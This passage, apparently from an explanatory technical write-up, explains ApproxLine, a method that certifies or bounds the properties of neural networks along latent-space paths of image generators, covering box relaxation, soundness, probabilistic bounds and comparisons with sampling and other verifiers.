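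A tight enough convex set will still work if the detector happens to be right on every image in the hull. But the detector was trained on photographs, so there is little reason to expect sensible answers on double exposures.

We can see the failure in the toy generator from the first section. Its path runs straight from the image (0, 0) to (1, 0), and then straight to (2, 1). The average of the end images is (1, 0.5). Let the detector's score be

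d = 0.25 − q + ReLU(p − 1).

On the path, q equals ReLU(p − 1), so the score is always 0.25 and the detector reports the attribute. Any convex set containing the path also contains the average image, where the score is −0.25. Therefore, no single convex set around the path can prove that the detector reports the attribute throughout.

We can prove that the detector is correct on both pieces by replacing one with a box and keeping the other exact. The piece from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is parallel to the p axis, so its bounding box is the piece itself, and interval arithmetic gives d = 0.25. If we keep the piece from (1, 0) to (2, 1) exact, the score is 0.25 at both ends and therefore everywhere between them. Neither the box nor the exact piece contains (1, 0.5), so the detector's mistake there doesn't affect the proof.

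A union of boxes can still be too coarse if one box is too large. The bounding box of the piece from (1, 0) to (2, 1) contains (1, 0.5), and interval arithmetic on that box gives a score range of −0.75 to 1.25, which is too wide to prove anything.

### One layer at a time

ApproxLine keeps a list of pieces and boxes, which at the start contains only the latent path. For a layer with weight matrix M and constants b, followed by ReLU, it updates the list in four steps:

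1. It applies the affine map to both ends of each piece. For a box with centre c and radius r (half its width in each coordinate), the new centre is Mc + b and the new radius is |M|r, where |M| is M without its minus signs.
2. It cuts each piece wherever a neuron's input changes sign, as ExactLine does.
3. It applies ReLU to the ends of the pieces and to the lower and upper bounds of the boxes.
4. If necessary, it relaxes the list to make it shorter.

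The formula for boxes is interval arithmetic in a different notation. For 2a − 3b + 1, the example from the first section, it gives centre 0.5 and radius 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the bounds are −2 and 3, as before.

(Anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode in the paper's appendix should note that it applies ReLU only to boxes. The main text and the worked example apply it to pieces as well.)

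Relaxation can replace a piece with its bounding box. If the piece runs from c to d, neuron i can take any value between min(cᵢ, dᵢ) and max(cᵢ, dᵢ) in the box. Relaxation can also replace several boxes with the smallest box that contains them all. The pseudocode also deletes any piece or box that lies entirely inside a newly made box, since the new box covers it.

A box lets each neuron vary independently, so a box around a piece of the image path includes images that take some pixels from one end of the piece and the rest from the other. This makes little difference if the two ends are almost the same image.

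### Why the result is sound

Let the layers be L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ₋₁, and let Aᵢ be the set of all points in the pieces and boxes that enter layer Lᵢ. Write Aᵢ′ for this set after relaxation. Mirman and colleagues derive soundness from three inclusions:

- X ⊆ A₀, because the list starts with the whole path X.
- Aᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ′, because both relaxation steps only add points.
- Lᵢ[Aᵢ′] ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁. For pieces, the new list contains exactly the layer's outputs. For boxes, interval arithmetic may add points but never loses any.

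Any code x on the path lies in A₀. Whenever the values entering layer Lᵢ lie in Aᵢ, they also lie in Aᵢ′, so the layer's output lies in Aᵢ₊₁. By induction, the network's output f(x) lies in Aₙ. If Aₙ lies within the set Y of acceptable outputs, then f(x) is acceptable for every x on the path. This is the deterministic claim, f[X] ⊆ Y.

The proof doesn't depend on which pieces the program relaxes, or when. A poor choice can make Aₙ too large to fit inside Y, but it can't lead to a false certificate. We can therefore choose pieces by any rule that works well in practice.

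If the program never relaxes, the inclusions for the path and for each layer become equalities, and it computes the same exact partition as ExactLine. If it puts the initial segment in a box, no pieces remain and the rest of the analysis is plain interval arithmetic. With a 64-number code, that box generally has 64 dimensions and includes codes that take each coordinate from a different point on the path. A proof for every code in the box would be much stronger than necessary, and interval bounds are rarely tight enough to give one.

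### A chain of four pieces

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-dimensional chain that stands for the generated path. It runs through the points

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2),

where (1, 2) is the image decoded from e₁ and (3.5, 2) is the image decoded from e₂.

The chain enters a ReLU layer. Its second coordinate is always positive, so only the first can cause a cut. That coordinate goes from 1 to −1 on the first piece and from −1 to 1 on the third, crossing zero halfway each time. The new cuts are at (0, 2.5) and (0, 4). After ReLU replaces the negative coordinates with zero, the chain has six pieces and runs through

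(1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2).

The first five pieces are short and close together. Their common bounding box has opposite corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5). The sixth piece is much longer and stays exact.

| Stage | Contents of the list | Stored points |
|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 4 pieces | 5 |
| After ReLU | 6 pieces | 7 |
| After relaxation | 1 box, 1 piece | 4 |

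A box needs two points, such as opposite corners, however many pieces it replaces. The exact chain needs 75% more points than the relaxed version. (Mirman and colleagues give this figure as 50%, which is actually the increase in the number of pieces from four to six.)

The last layer computes two class scores, s₁ = 0.5x + 0.5y and s₂ = x − 0.25y, from a point (x, y). In the box, s₁ is at least 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and s₂ is at most 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Class 1 therefore has the higher score everywhere in the box, including points such as (1, 3) that aren't on the chain.

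At the far end of the exact piece, (3.5, 2), the scores are s₁ = 2.75 and s₂ = 3, so class 2 wins. This makes e₂ a counterexample to the claim that class 1 wins on the whole path.

### Choosing which pieces to box

A real chain can have thousands of pieces, so the program needs a rule for choosing which ones to relax. The published rule has two parameters, a relaxation percentage p between 0 and 1 and a clustering parameter k. Before each convolutional layer, the program looks for chains of connected pieces with more than 1,000 nodes, where a node is an end of a piece. It leaves shorter chains alone. For a chain with t nodes, it works as follows:

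1. It computes the p-th percentile of the lengths of all the pieces in the chain. For p = 0.02, 2% of the pieces are at or below this length.
2. It follows the chain in order and replaces each piece with its bounding box. It stops at the end of the chain, after visiting more than t/k nodes, or when it meets a piece strictly longer than the percentile.
3. It merges all the boxes from this run into one.
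4. It skips the next piece, which stays exact, and starts a new run on the rest of the chain.

If the program stopped because a piece was too long, it presumably skips that piece. It presumably measures the length at the current layer, since that length determines the size of the box.

The six-piece chain is far below the 1,000-node minimum, but without that minimum, p = 0.8 and k = 1 would give exactly the box in the example. Its pieces have lengths of about 1.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 and 3.5, so the 80th percentile is about 1.1. The run covers the first five pieces, which have six nodes, and stops before the sixth because it is too long.

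Suppose a chain has 10,001 nodes and k = 100. With p = 1, no piece is too long, so each run ends after about 100 pieces. This gives about 100 boxes with single exact pieces between them, which take roughly 400 points to store.

Each of these boxes is still convex, so it contains the average of the images at the two ends of its run. But each run covers only about 1% of the pieces, so if the head turns gradually, the two images show nearly the same pose. Their average is then a slightly blurred face, which the detector is more likely to classify correctly.

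With p = 0.02, the setting in Mirman and colleagues' CelebA experiments, only about 200 of the 10,000 pieces are short enough to box. Even if they were all adjacent, boxing them would save at most 2% of the stored points. If they are scattered, boxing them increases the number of points, because boxing m neighbouring pieces in the middle of a chain removes the m − 1 nodes between them but adds two corners. It saves points only if m is at least 4.

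Boxing an isolated piece prevents later layers from cutting it, but it also breaks the chain. 200 scattered boxes would leave chains of about 50 pieces, well below the 1,000-node minimum. The rule would no longer apply to these chains unless new cuts made them long enough again. A setting of 0.02 therefore can't save much memory by itself.

Mirman and colleagues use p = 0 for exact analysis. The rule as written would still box the shortest piece in a long chain, because that piece is not strictly longer than the minimum. Presumably their program turns relaxation off when p is 0.

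The paper doesn't explain why relaxation happens before convolutional layers, but memory is a likely reason. If transposed convolutions count as convolutional layers, the first relaxation in the CelebA generator comes just before its widest layer, where each stored point uses the most memory.

### When memory runs out

Most of the saving probably comes from a schedule that Mirman and colleagues use when an attempt runs out of memory. The program increases p, which makes longer pieces eligible, and reduces k, which allows longer runs. It then restarts from the beginning of the network.

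The schedule has two versions. After each failure, schedule A multiplies p by 1.5 and schedule B multiplies it by 3. Both multiply k by 0.95, cap p at 1, and keep k at 5 or above. The table shows the values for the starting points used in the experiments, with k rounded to whole numbers.

| Attempt | Schedule A: p, k | Schedule B: p, k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, 100 | 0.02, 200 |
| 2 | 0.03, 95 | 0.06, 190 |
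| 3 | 0.045, 90 | 0.18, 181 |
| 4 | 0.068, 86 | 0.54, 171 |
| 5 | 0.10, 81 | 1, 163 |
| 11 | 1, 60 | 1, 120 |

Many other verifiers work in the opposite direction, starting with a rough approximation and refining it. Mirman and colleagues found that their runs were only occasionally short of memory and rarely short of time, so starting with the most precise setting that usually works was faster overall. In their comparison of methods, the 60-second limit covers all attempts together, so each failed attempt leaves less time for the next.

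A result reported for p = 0.02 may therefore come from a run that finished with a much larger p. This doesn't affect soundness, because the inclusions hold for every setting.

The schedule responds only to a lack of memory. If a coarse attempt finishes but its boxes are too large to prove the property, the schedule doesn't go back to a finer setting.

### When a box crosses the decision boundary

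After the last layer, the program checks whether each piece and box lies inside Y, the set of acceptable outputs. If they all do, the property holds on the whole path.

If part of an exact piece lies outside Y, the property is false, because every point on the piece is the network's true output for some code on the path. A box that lies entirely outside Y also disproves the property, since it contains at least one true output. But if a box lies only partly outside Y, the true outputs in it could all be inside Y, so the result is "unknown".

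In the two-dimensional example, suppose the path stops 90% of the way along the last piece, at (3.25, 2.25). Class 1 wins when s₁ − s₂ = 0.75y − 0.5x is positive. This difference is 0.0625 at the new endpoint and larger on the rest of the path, so class 1 wins everywhere. The box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5) and the exact last piece are together enough to prove this.

Suppose we put the entire shortened path in one box, from (0, 2) to (3.25, 4.5). At the corner (3.25, 2), the difference is 1.5 − 1.625 = −0.125, so class 2 wins there. This corner combines the first coordinate of the path's end with the second coordinate of its start. No code on the path produces it, so it is not a counterexample. The network is right on the whole path, but the analysis can't prove that with this box.

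When Mirman and colleagues tested four generators on a turning head, every attribute that ApproxLine could not verify did fail somewhere on the path, so the boxes left none of the 160 combinations of generator and attribute undecided. The test covered only one photograph and its mirror image.

### Why early boxes grow most

A box is largest relative to the outputs it has to cover when many layers follow it. Suppose two values a and b are always equal along a piece and range from −1 to 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds these two results, which gives 2a, between −2 and 2. (We leave out ReLU to keep the arithmetic simple.)

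If we box the piece before the first layer, a + b and a − b each get the range −2 to 2, so their sum gets the range −4 to 4. If we box it after the first layer instead, the box keeps a − b at 0, its value along the whole piece, and the sum gets the correct range of −2 to 2. Boxing early doubles the width of the final range because it discards the fact that a and b are equal, and the first layer's output depends on that fact.

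We can estimate the effect in a real detector from one neuron with n inputs and weights of size w, where each input varies by up to r. In a box, the contributions can all have the same sign, so the neuron's value can vary by nwr. Along a piece, the contributions have fixed signs and partly cancel. If the signs are random, the total is typically about √n × wr. Each layer therefore makes the box about √n times larger relative to the piece.

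The table applies this to the four layers of Mirman and colleagues' CelebA detector.

| Box made just before | Inputs per neuron | Extra growth in this layer | Extra growth by the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 48 | 7 | 100,000 |
| Second convolution | 256 | 16 | 14,000 |
| First fully connected layer | 8,192 | 91 | 900 |
| Last layer | 100 | 10 | 10 |

These figures are rough, because trained weights don't have random signs and inactive neurons stop some of the growth, but they show why the rule boxes short pieces first. With a factor of 100,000, a piece along which the score changes by 10⁻⁶ would give score bounds 0.1 apart. That may still be narrow enough for a proof, but a piece ten times as long would give bounds 1 apart. The bounds can widen even more for a box made inside the generator, because it has more layers to pass through.

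*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this looseness by comparing how fast boxes grow as they pass through a network. Computing the tightest possible box is intractable for ReLU networks in general. But if a box is small enough that no neuron changes sign inside it, the network is affine there and the comparison is exact. Boxes around very short pieces should often be close to this case.

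Relaxing later would avoid much of the growth, but early boxes save the most memory, because every later layer would otherwise keep cutting the pieces they replace. So if the result is "unknown", it is better to refine only the boxes that caused it. A program that records which stretch of the latent path each box covers can rerun the exact analysis on that stretch alone. The stretch has fewer pieces than the whole path, so it may fit in memory. Testing a few codes from the stretch first takes even less computation and could find a real counterexample.

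We could also use a hybrid box, which carries dependencies between neurons exactly through affine layers and uses interval bounds only at neurons whose input may change sign. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes it as strictly tighter than interval arithmetic, with a size that doesn't grow with the network's depth. For a single piece, the hybrid box could start as the piece itself, stored as a midpoint and a direction, which takes no more memory than an ordinary box. Merging many pieces that point in different directions is harder, because we would have to either store a direction for each, which uses up the memory that merging should save, or enclose them all in an ordinary box, which loses the dependencies.

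## Bounding the fraction of a path that satisfies a property

If one box lies partly outside the acceptable outputs, the deterministic analysis can only return "unknown" for the whole path, even if the box covers 1% of it. The probabilistic version of ApproxLine records the fraction of the path that each piece and box covers. If all the other pieces and boxes lie within the acceptable outputs, the probabilistic version can prove that the property holds on at least 99% of the path.

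### Weights

Every piece and box on ApproxLine's list has a weight λ, the share of the latent path that it represents. The analysis starts with a single piece of weight 1, and the total stays at 1 throughout:

- Affine maps and ReLU move the pieces and boxes but leave their weights alone.
- Cutting a piece divides its weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts.
- A box takes over the weight of the piece it replaces.
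- Merging boxes adds their weights.

A piece's weight is spread uniformly along it. An affine map preserves ratios along a line, so the weight stays uniform from layer to layer and the program doesn't need to store anything else. If a layer maps a whole piece to one point, all of the piece's weight is at that point.

For a box, the program knows only the total. The weight could be spread evenly through the box or concentrated in one corner.

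The chain from the previous section runs through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Mirman and colleagues give its four pieces the weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the pieces are about 2.2, 0.5, 2.2 and 3.5 long. The second piece has the same weight as the first but is less than a quarter as long, because the weights measure length in latent space and the image changes slowly on that piece as the code moves.

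ReLU cuts the first and third pieces in half, so the six resulting pieces have weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The box that replaces the first five has weight 0.6.

A new box may also cover other pieces or boxes on the list. The published pseudocode adds the weight of each covered item to the first new box that contains it and then stops searching, so it never counts a weight twice.

### Why probabilities don't compose

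If a code x has distribution μ, the output f(x) of a network is random too. Its distribution is the pushforward of μ under f, written f∗μ. The pushforward gives a set S of outputs the probability of all the inputs that lead into it:

f∗μ(S) = μ({x : f(x) ∈ S}).

For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 2, then ReLU(x − 1) is exactly 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1.

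Deterministic claims about the generator and the detector can be combined directly. If the generator maps the whole path into a set B of images, and the detector is right on all of B, then the detector is right on the whole path. But if the detector is right on only 90% of B by volume, we can't conclude anything about the path, because it has no volume and could lie entirely in the other 10%. To combine probabilistic claims about the two networks, we need to know how probability is distributed over B.

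Mirman and colleagues solve this by replacing sets of values with sets of distributions. Let M contain only the input distribution μ, and let N contain every output distribution ν for which l ≤ ν(Y) ≤ u, where Y is again the set of acceptable outputs. The probabilistic claim becomes

f∗[M] ⊆ N,

which has the same form as the deterministic claim f[X] ⊆ Y. We can therefore prove it one layer at a time, by finding sets of distributions Aᵢ such that (Lᵢ)∗[Aᵢ] ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁ for each layer Lᵢ.

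In ApproxLine, Aᵢ contains every distribution of the form

λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + … + λₖμₖ,

with one term for each piece or box on the list. If item j is a piece, μⱼ must be the uniform distribution on it. If item j is a box, μⱼ can be any distribution inside the box. We can think of the sum as a draw in two steps, which first picks item j with probability λⱼ and then picks a point according to μⱼ.

Relaxing a piece to its bounding box only enlarges Aᵢ, since the uniform distribution on the piece is one of the distributions on the box. The soundness argument from the previous section therefore still applies, and the true output distribution is always in the final set.

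A single box around the whole path allows every distribution on the box, so the only probability bounds it can give are [0, 0], [1, 1] and [0, 1]. It can't prove, for example, that a probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8. A single zonotope has the same limitation. Mirman and colleagues argue that PROVEN, an earlier method that gets probability bounds from linear relaxations, would also give a lower bound of 0 on such paths, because its relaxation has to include nonsensical images such as the double exposure.

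### Deriving the bounds

After the last layer, any distribution ν in the final set assigns Y a probability equal to the sum of λⱼμⱼ(Y) over all pieces and boxes.

For piece j, μⱼ(Y) is the fraction that lies in Y. When linear conditions define Y, the crossing-ratio formula gives this fraction exactly. We write e for the total contribution of the pieces.

A box contributes its full weight if it lies inside Y and nothing if it lies outside. If it lies partly inside, μⱼ could put all the weight on acceptable points or none of it, so the box contributes anything from 0 to λⱼ. The smallest and largest possible totals are

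l = e + (weight of the boxes inside Y)

u = e + (weight of the boxes that touch Y),

where "touch" includes lying inside. The width u − l is therefore the weight of the undecided boxes, the ones that lie partly inside Y. Exact pieces never add to the width, even where the answer changes along them.

Some distribution in the final set attains each bound, so the list can't give tighter bounds. But the list allows many distributions that the network doesn't produce, and the true fraction may lie anywhere between l and u.

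To bound the average fraction over several paths, we average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. If one of 100 paths has the uninformative bounds 0 and 1, it adds 0.01 to the gap between the averaged bounds, however precise the other 99 results are.

### The weighted chain

The table gives the exact fraction of the latent path on which y − x exceeds 2, where (x, y) is a point on the chain after ReLU.

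| Piece | Weight | y − x | Share above 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 | 1 to 2.5 | 1/3 | 0.033 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 | 2.5 to 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 | 3 to 3.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 | 4 to 3.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | 3.5 to −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.653 |

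ApproxLine has only the box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5), with weight 0.6, and the last piece. In the box, y − x ranges from 2 − 1 = 1 to 4.5 − 0 = 4.5, so the box is undecided. The last piece still contributes 0.12. The bounds are therefore l = 0.12 and u = 0.12 + 0.6 = 0.72, which contain the true value but are too wide to be very useful.

The same box gives exact bounds for the property y > x. Every point in the box has y ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1, so the entire 0.6 of the path it covers satisfies the property. On the last piece, y − x falls from 3.5 to −1.5 and reaches zero 70% of the way along, which adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Both bounds are therefore 0.88.

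In their worked example, Mirman and colleagues calculate how often class 1 wins. They first count a piece only if all of it satisfies the property, which gives a lower bound of 0.6 from the box alone. They then note that the exact fraction of a piece that satisfies the property is available. Class 1 wins on the first 92% of the last piece, so the full formula gives 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.4 = 0.968 for both the lower and upper bounds.

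### Heavy boxes and light ones

Smaller boxes would narrow the bounds for y − x > 2. Suppose we put the first piece in one box, the next three in another and the fifth in a third. Only the first box is undecided, and its weight is 0.1, so the bounds become 0.62 and 0.72. This saves no memory on this short chain, because the three boxes and the remaining piece take eight stored points and the exact chain takes seven. On a chain of thousands of pieces, we could use many low-weight boxes and still store fewer points than the exact chain.

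The published relaxation rule chooses pieces by their length and ignores their weight, but an undecided box affects the width only through its weight. A run with 1% of a chain's nodes can hold far more than 1% of the weight if the image changes slowly there. Limiting each box's weight would be a simple safeguard. With a limit of 0.001, for example, five undecided boxes could add at most 0.005 to the width.

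### Distributions other than the uniform one

When the distribution on the path isn't uniform, cutting a piece gives each part a weight equal to its probability. Let H(α) be the probability that a random point lies between the start of the path and position α. The stretch from a to b then has weight H(b) − H(a).

In the loan example, the approval score exceeds the premium from α = 5/9 onward. Under the uniform distribution, the probability of this is 4/9, or about 0.44. If later ages are more likely, with H(α) = α², the probability becomes 1 − 25/81, or about 0.69. The cuts are the same in both cases, so changing the distribution on an exact partition doesn't require running the network again.

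### What sampling would cost

The obvious alternative is to decode random codes from the path and count how often the property holds. Mirman and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals for this comparison. If k of n samples succeed, the 99.99% confidence interval contains every success probability p for which "k or more successes" and "k or fewer successes" each have a probability of at least 0.00005.

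If all n samples succeed, the interval's upper end is 1 and its lower end is the p for which pⁿ = 0.00005. Mirman and colleagues required a width of 0.002, so the lower end must be 0.998. Solving 0.998ⁿ = 0.00005 gives n ≈ 4,947.

Otherwise the width is about 2 × 3.89 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed fraction, and far more samples are needed.

| Fraction that satisfies the property | Samples for a width of 0.002 |
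|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,000 |
| 0.99 | about 150,000 |
| 0.95 | about 720,000 |
| 0.5 | about 3.8 million |

Mirman and colleagues sampled until the Clopper–Pearson interval was narrow enough, then discarded those samples and drew the same number again. They had to do this because the interval assumes a number of samples fixed in advance, and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough breaks this assumption.

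Halving the width of a confidence interval estimated by sampling takes four times as many samples, unless nearly all of them agree. ApproxLine bounded one attribute's consistency, about 0.835, to within 0.00006. Matching that precision by sampling would take about 2.3 billion images.

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra samples. Suppose we compute separate intervals for 40 attributes on 100 paths, each at 99.99% confidence. The expected number of wrong intervals among these 4,000 could be as high as 0.4. Being 99.99% confident that all of them are correct takes only about twice as many samples.

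Random sampling also does not use the fact that neighbouring codes usually get the same answer. If we could prove that the answer changes only once along the path, we could locate that change to within a thousandth of the path by testing codes spaced that far apart.

### When to sample

Sampling makes sense when a rough estimate is enough, or when the networks are too large for the exact method or contain layers it doesn't support. The number of samples needed depends on the fraction being estimated and the desired width of the bounds, not on the size of the network or the dimension of the input. Sampling also runs the deployed program itself, including its rounding. A few thousand images are enough to tell whether a detector is right on about 60% or about 90% of a path.

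A guaranteed bound is worth the extra work when small failures matter. If the detector fails on one ten-thousandth of the path, the 4,947 samples from the first row of the table have about a 61% chance of missing that stretch. Sampling also can't prove that a fraction is exactly 1, whereas ApproxLine's lower bound is exactly 1 whenever every piece and box lies inside Y.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call methods "probably sound" if their proofs are valid only with a chosen probability, and prefer bounds that hold with certainty in critical applications such as medicine and autonomous driving. But if an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and the samples are drawn correctly, certainty alone is a weak reason to prefer ApproxLine. The stronger reasons are that it can produce narrow bounds and can prove that no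 point on the path fails.

### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a theory of sound approximation that replaces a program's exact behaviour with something simpler that still covers it, such as an interval for each variable. *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics* (Monniaux, 2000) extended ordinary analyses to programs with random inputs and random number generators, and *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Monerau, 2012) developed a general framework. Mirman and colleagues describe ApproxLine as an instance of probabilistic abstract interpretation, and believe it was the first use of that theory on neural networks.

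Cousot and Monerau treat a random program as a collection of deterministic programs. A random draw at the start selects a scenario, which fixes every random choice the program will make. For a latent path, the scenario is the position α, and each α gives one output.

The framework allows an analyst to merge scenarios. The merged scenario has the sum of their probabilities, and any of their outcomes may occur in it, but the individual outcomes have no assigned probabilities. ApproxLine adds the weights in the same way when it merges boxes. Merging all scenarios into one gives ordinary abstract interpretation, just as putting the whole path in one box leaves only the bounds 0 and 1.

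Random statements in the middle of a program are the main difficulty in this framework, because the analyst has to design a sound rule for each. A deterministic statement does the same thing in every scenario, so the distribution after it depends only on the distribution before it. A ReLU network has no random statements once we have drawn the latent code, so every layer is an easy case. *Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* focuses on deterministic programs and reuses existing analyses to get upper and lower probability bounds for any input distribution.

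Cousot and Monerau also point out that proved probabilities need not add up. An analysis may prove a higher probability for "x is between 0 and 10" than the sum of those it proves for "x is between 0 and 5" and "x is between 5 and 10". The same happens in the weighted chain, where ApproxLine proves a probability of at least 0.12 that y − x exceeds 2 and at least 0.28 that it does not, leaving 0.6, which is the weight of the undecided box.

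### Bounds for inputs with more dimensions

Measuring the fraction of a general input region that satisfies a property is #P-hard. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are instead of whether one exists. On a line, a ReLU network's exact partition reduces the measurement to adding up the lengths of the parts that satisfy the property, although the partition may have too many pieces for this to be practical.

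Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, PV, handles inputs with several dimensions by dividing the input space into boxes. It starts with one box around all the inputs and the bounds l = 0 and u = 1, then repeats four steps:

1. It selects a batch of undecided boxes, for example those with the highest probability.
2. It runs a standard verifier, such as CROWN, on each of them.
3. If a box certainly satisfies the property, it adds the box's probability to l. If a box certainly violates the property, it subtracts the box's probability from u.
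4. It splits each remaining box of the batch in two and puts the halves back on the list.

As in ApproxLine, u − l is the total probability of the undecided boxes. But PV splits these boxes and analyzes the pieces, so its bounds keep improving. Boetius and colleagues prove that with suitable rules for selecting and splitting boxes, the bounds converge to the true probability, provided the score has probability 0 of being exactly zero. They do not address rounding errors in the probability calculations.

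On a set of robustness problems for the five-input ACAS Xu network, PV took 21 seconds on average. An earlier tool with guaranteed bounds, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also compute a guaranteed range. They use samples to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and fit regression trees to the samples to decide how to divide the input space. The samples presumably affect only this division, since otherwise the range would hold only with some confidence.

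*SAVER (2024)* is a sampling-based toolbox, so its guarantees are statistical. It can also compute how much the set of acceptable outputs must be enlarged to reach a required probability. For example, it could compute how far to lower an attribute detector's threshold for "bald" so that 95% of a path passes.

These methods require different things of the input distribution.

| Method | Input region | What it requires of the distribution |
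|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine | Line segment | The probability of any stretch of the segment |
| PV | Box, which may be unbounded | A closed formula for the probability of any box |
| Sampling | Any | A way to draw samples |

Independent coordinates with standard distributions satisfy PV's requirement, as do mixtures and Bayesian networks built from them. To handle a Gaussian with correlated coordinates, Boetius and colleagues add an affine layer that produces them from independent ones. They enclose a region with slanted flat sides in a box and compute a conditional probability, which requires the region to have a probability above zero.

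A latent path fails that last condition because a line has probability zero in a 64-dimensional space. The affine first layer described earlier avoids this by making α the only input. PV would then split the interval from 0 to 1. If the answer changes only once along the path, the part containing that change would be about a millionth of the path after 20 halvings, so the bounds could be very narrow if the verifier can decide the neighbouring parts. PV also supports tanh, so it could analyze decoders that ExactLine can't.

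PV's requirement also allows a Gaussian distribution over the whole latent space, which would avoid the arbitrary choice of two endpoints. But halving each of 64 coordinates once gives 2⁶⁴ boxes, or about 18 billion billion. PV doesn't have to split every coordinate and may decide some boxes early, but nothing guarantees that the rest will be few enough to check.

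## Measured precision and speed against other methods

Mirman and colleagues compared ApproxLine with exact analysis, a convex relaxation and random sampling on paths between pairs of faces. ApproxLine gave by far the narrowest bounds. However, the way they scored failures exaggerates its lead, and they could have used stronger versions of the other methods.

### One hundred pairs of faces

The generator was the decoder of CycleAE₃₂, an autoencoder with 32 latent dimensions. Mirman and colleagues adapted CycleAE₃₂ from CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, and trained it for 200 passes through the data. The decoder has 74,128 neurons and produces 64-by-64-pixel images. The attribute detector has 24,676 neurons.

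Each method had to bound the mean attribute consistency over all 40 attributes and the same 100 pairs of photographs. All ran on one graphics card with 12 GB of memory, with a 60-second limit.

| Method | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine (p = 0.02, k = 100) | Mean width below 0.002, in under 30 s on average | Certain |
| Exact analysis | Often ran out of memory | Certain |
| Hybrid zonotope | Fastest, but proved nothing | Certain |
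| Sampling | Often ran out of time | 99.99% confidence |

A hybrid zonotope keeps some of a zonotope's shared variables and uses intervals for the rest. In this comparison, it had to enclose the whole path in one convex set, which also contained blends of different images on the path.

If a method ran out of time or memory on a pair, Mirman and colleagues recorded its bounds as 0 and 1. One such failure adds 0.01 to the mean width over the 100 pairs. ApproxLine's mean width was below 0.002, so it must have finished every pair, though it may have needed several attempts for some.

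### How failures affect the mean widths

Exact analysis either finishes with a width of 0 or fails with a width of 1, so its mean width is the share of pairs on which it failed. A mean width of 0.4, for example, would mean that it failed on 40 of the 100 pairs and finished with a width of 0 on the other 60. The mean width reflects the size of the graphics card's memory, not the method's precision.

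Processing the path in sections, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's program can, would have avoided many of these failures but taken more time. Mirman and colleagues found that exact analysis and ApproxLine had similar running times, but a run that exhausts the memory stops early, so we can't infer how long complete exact runs would take. On the smaller networks described below, exact analysis took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. At the same ratio, it would need roughly a minute per pair on CelebA, close to the limit. The ratio could well be higher on CelebA, since ApproxLine can save more time on larger networks.

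The scoring also puts sampling at a disadvantage. Mirman and colleagues set its target width to 0.002, the best result they got with ApproxLine, and counted any wider interval as a failure. Suppose the card can decode and classify 1,000 images a second, and the true consistency is 0.95. Reaching the target takes about 720,000 samples, or 12 minutes, so the recorded width is 1. But the 60,000 samples that fit into a minute would give an interval about 0.007 wide. Fixing the number of samples in advance would be enough to use them all.

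The scoring is fair for someone who needs a width of 0.002 within a minute on this card. A better comparison of precision would report how many pairs each method finished, how wide its bounds were on those pairs, and what it could have reported when it ran out of time.

### The comparison on digits

Zonotope and DeepZono, two convex methods that are more precise, needed too much memory to analyze the CelebA networks on the card, so Mirman and colleagues compared them with ApproxLine on MNIST. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) with 50 latent numbers. A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over codes instead of a single code. The detector had ten outputs, one for each digit.

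Neither zonotope method proved anything on the 100 pairs. Exact analysis gave perfect bounds and no longer ran out of memory, but it took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. No method timed out.

The paper gives two different sizes for these networks:

| Source | Decoder neurons | Detector neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 74,128 | 23,820 |
| Appendix | 14,512 | 4,804 |

The appendix is probably right. The decoder it describes has 14,512 neurons before the output, in layers of 400, 1,568 and 16 × 28 × 28 = 12,544. The detector's layers of 16 × 14 × 14, 32 × 7 × 7 and 100 neurons add up to 4,804. The main text's 74,128 may be a copying mistake, since it is also the size of the CelebA decoder.

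If so, the MNIST networks were about a fifth the size of the CelebA ones. Exact analysis at that size takes only about twice as long as approximation, so there is little reason to give up exact answers for networks this small. ApproxLine also used p = 0.95 here instead of 0.02, which makes nearly all pieces in a long chain eligible for boxing.

### Turning heads and added mustaches

For the head-turning test, Mirman and colleagues trained four generators for 20 epochs each, a VAE and a CycleAE with 32 latent dimensions and another of each with 64. Even with the worst generator, ApproxLine certified 32 of the 40 attributes along the entire path.

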